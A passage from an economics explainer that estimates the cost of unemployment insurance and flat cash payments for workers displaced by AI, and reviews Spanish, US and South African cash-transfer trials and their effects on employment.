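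The estimate of 3% of GDP could be too high or too low. The 60% includes employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance, so replacing half of take-home pay would cost less. But AI may displace well-paid people first, and if they earned one and a half times the average, the cost would be 4.5% of GDP. The state would also lose the tax they used to pay. The 3% is the cost for each year they stay out of work, which is manageable during a recession but much harder to sustain permanently.

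A flat payment is cheaper. Giving $1,000 a month to a tenth of US workers, about 17 million people, would cost about $200 billion a year, or under 1% of GDP. Giving it to every American adult would cost about a tenth of GDP before the government recovered any of it through tax. But for a former software engineer with a mortgage, living on $1,000 a month would mean a steep drop in income.

The arithmetic also shows when insurance stops working. If a share *u* of the labour force is unemployed, and each unemployed person gets a fraction *r* of an average wage, then everyone still in work has to contribute this share of their pay:

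contribution rate = *r* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

Replacing half of lost pay would take about 2% of the wages of those still working at the current US unemployment rate, and 5.6% if one worker in ten were unemployed. It would take 25% at South Africa's official unemployment rate and 39% at its LU3 rate. Long before the cost gets that high, a government has to reduce the benefit, restrict who can claim it, or find money outside wages, and South Africa does all three.

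### Trials of larger payments

Two experiments in richer countries tested payments much larger than the SRD grant. One was the Spanish trial in which recipients were 20% less likely to work. If 50 of every 100 people in the comparison group had a job, 40 of every 100 recipients would have one.

*The Employment Effects of Generous and Unconditional Cash Support* also tested two ways to reduce this effect. Assigning recipients to a plan meant to get them into work made no difference, but withdrawing the payment more slowly as their earnings rose did help. That counts against the SRD grant's rule, under which someone whose income is R1 over the limit loses the whole R370. The fall in employment seems to come from people with children, so some parents were probably replacing paid work with looking after their families.

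An American experiment by Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%. According to the team's 2024 working paper, recipients were 2 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to be in the labour force, worked a little over an hour less a week, and did not end up in better jobs. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected a basic income to reduce participation by the same 2 points.

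Larger payments reduced work, modestly in one trial and by a large amount in the other. Estimates for the SRD grant suggest that it increased work, but that grant is far smaller than a wage and the people studied had no jobs to give up.

A generous payment that leads some people to stop looking for work does less harm where jobs are scarce. If there are 100 people and 80 jobs, and four people stop looking, employers still fill all 80 jobs from the other 96, and output does not change. If there are 100 jobs for the same 100 people, four stay empty. The US trial ran in a labour market much more like the second case, so the same reduction in work would do less harm in South Africa. Neither experiment can measure this directly, because each paid too few people to affect how easily others found jobs. Both payments were also temporary, and people might be more willing to give up work for one they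 expected to last.

This reasoning fits AI job loss only if jobs become scarce everywhere at once, which does not happen in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. Employers in those scenarios have too many applicants for office work and too few for nursing or wiring houses, and the country gets richer faster if people move into the jobs that are short of workers. Paying a former manager half their old salary with no end date could slow that move and leave jobs unfilled that the rest of the population needs done. It could also support the manager through the two years it takes to train as a nurse. The trials offer little guidance on which effect would be stronger, because they recruited people on low incomes, few of whom had a well-paid career to wait for.
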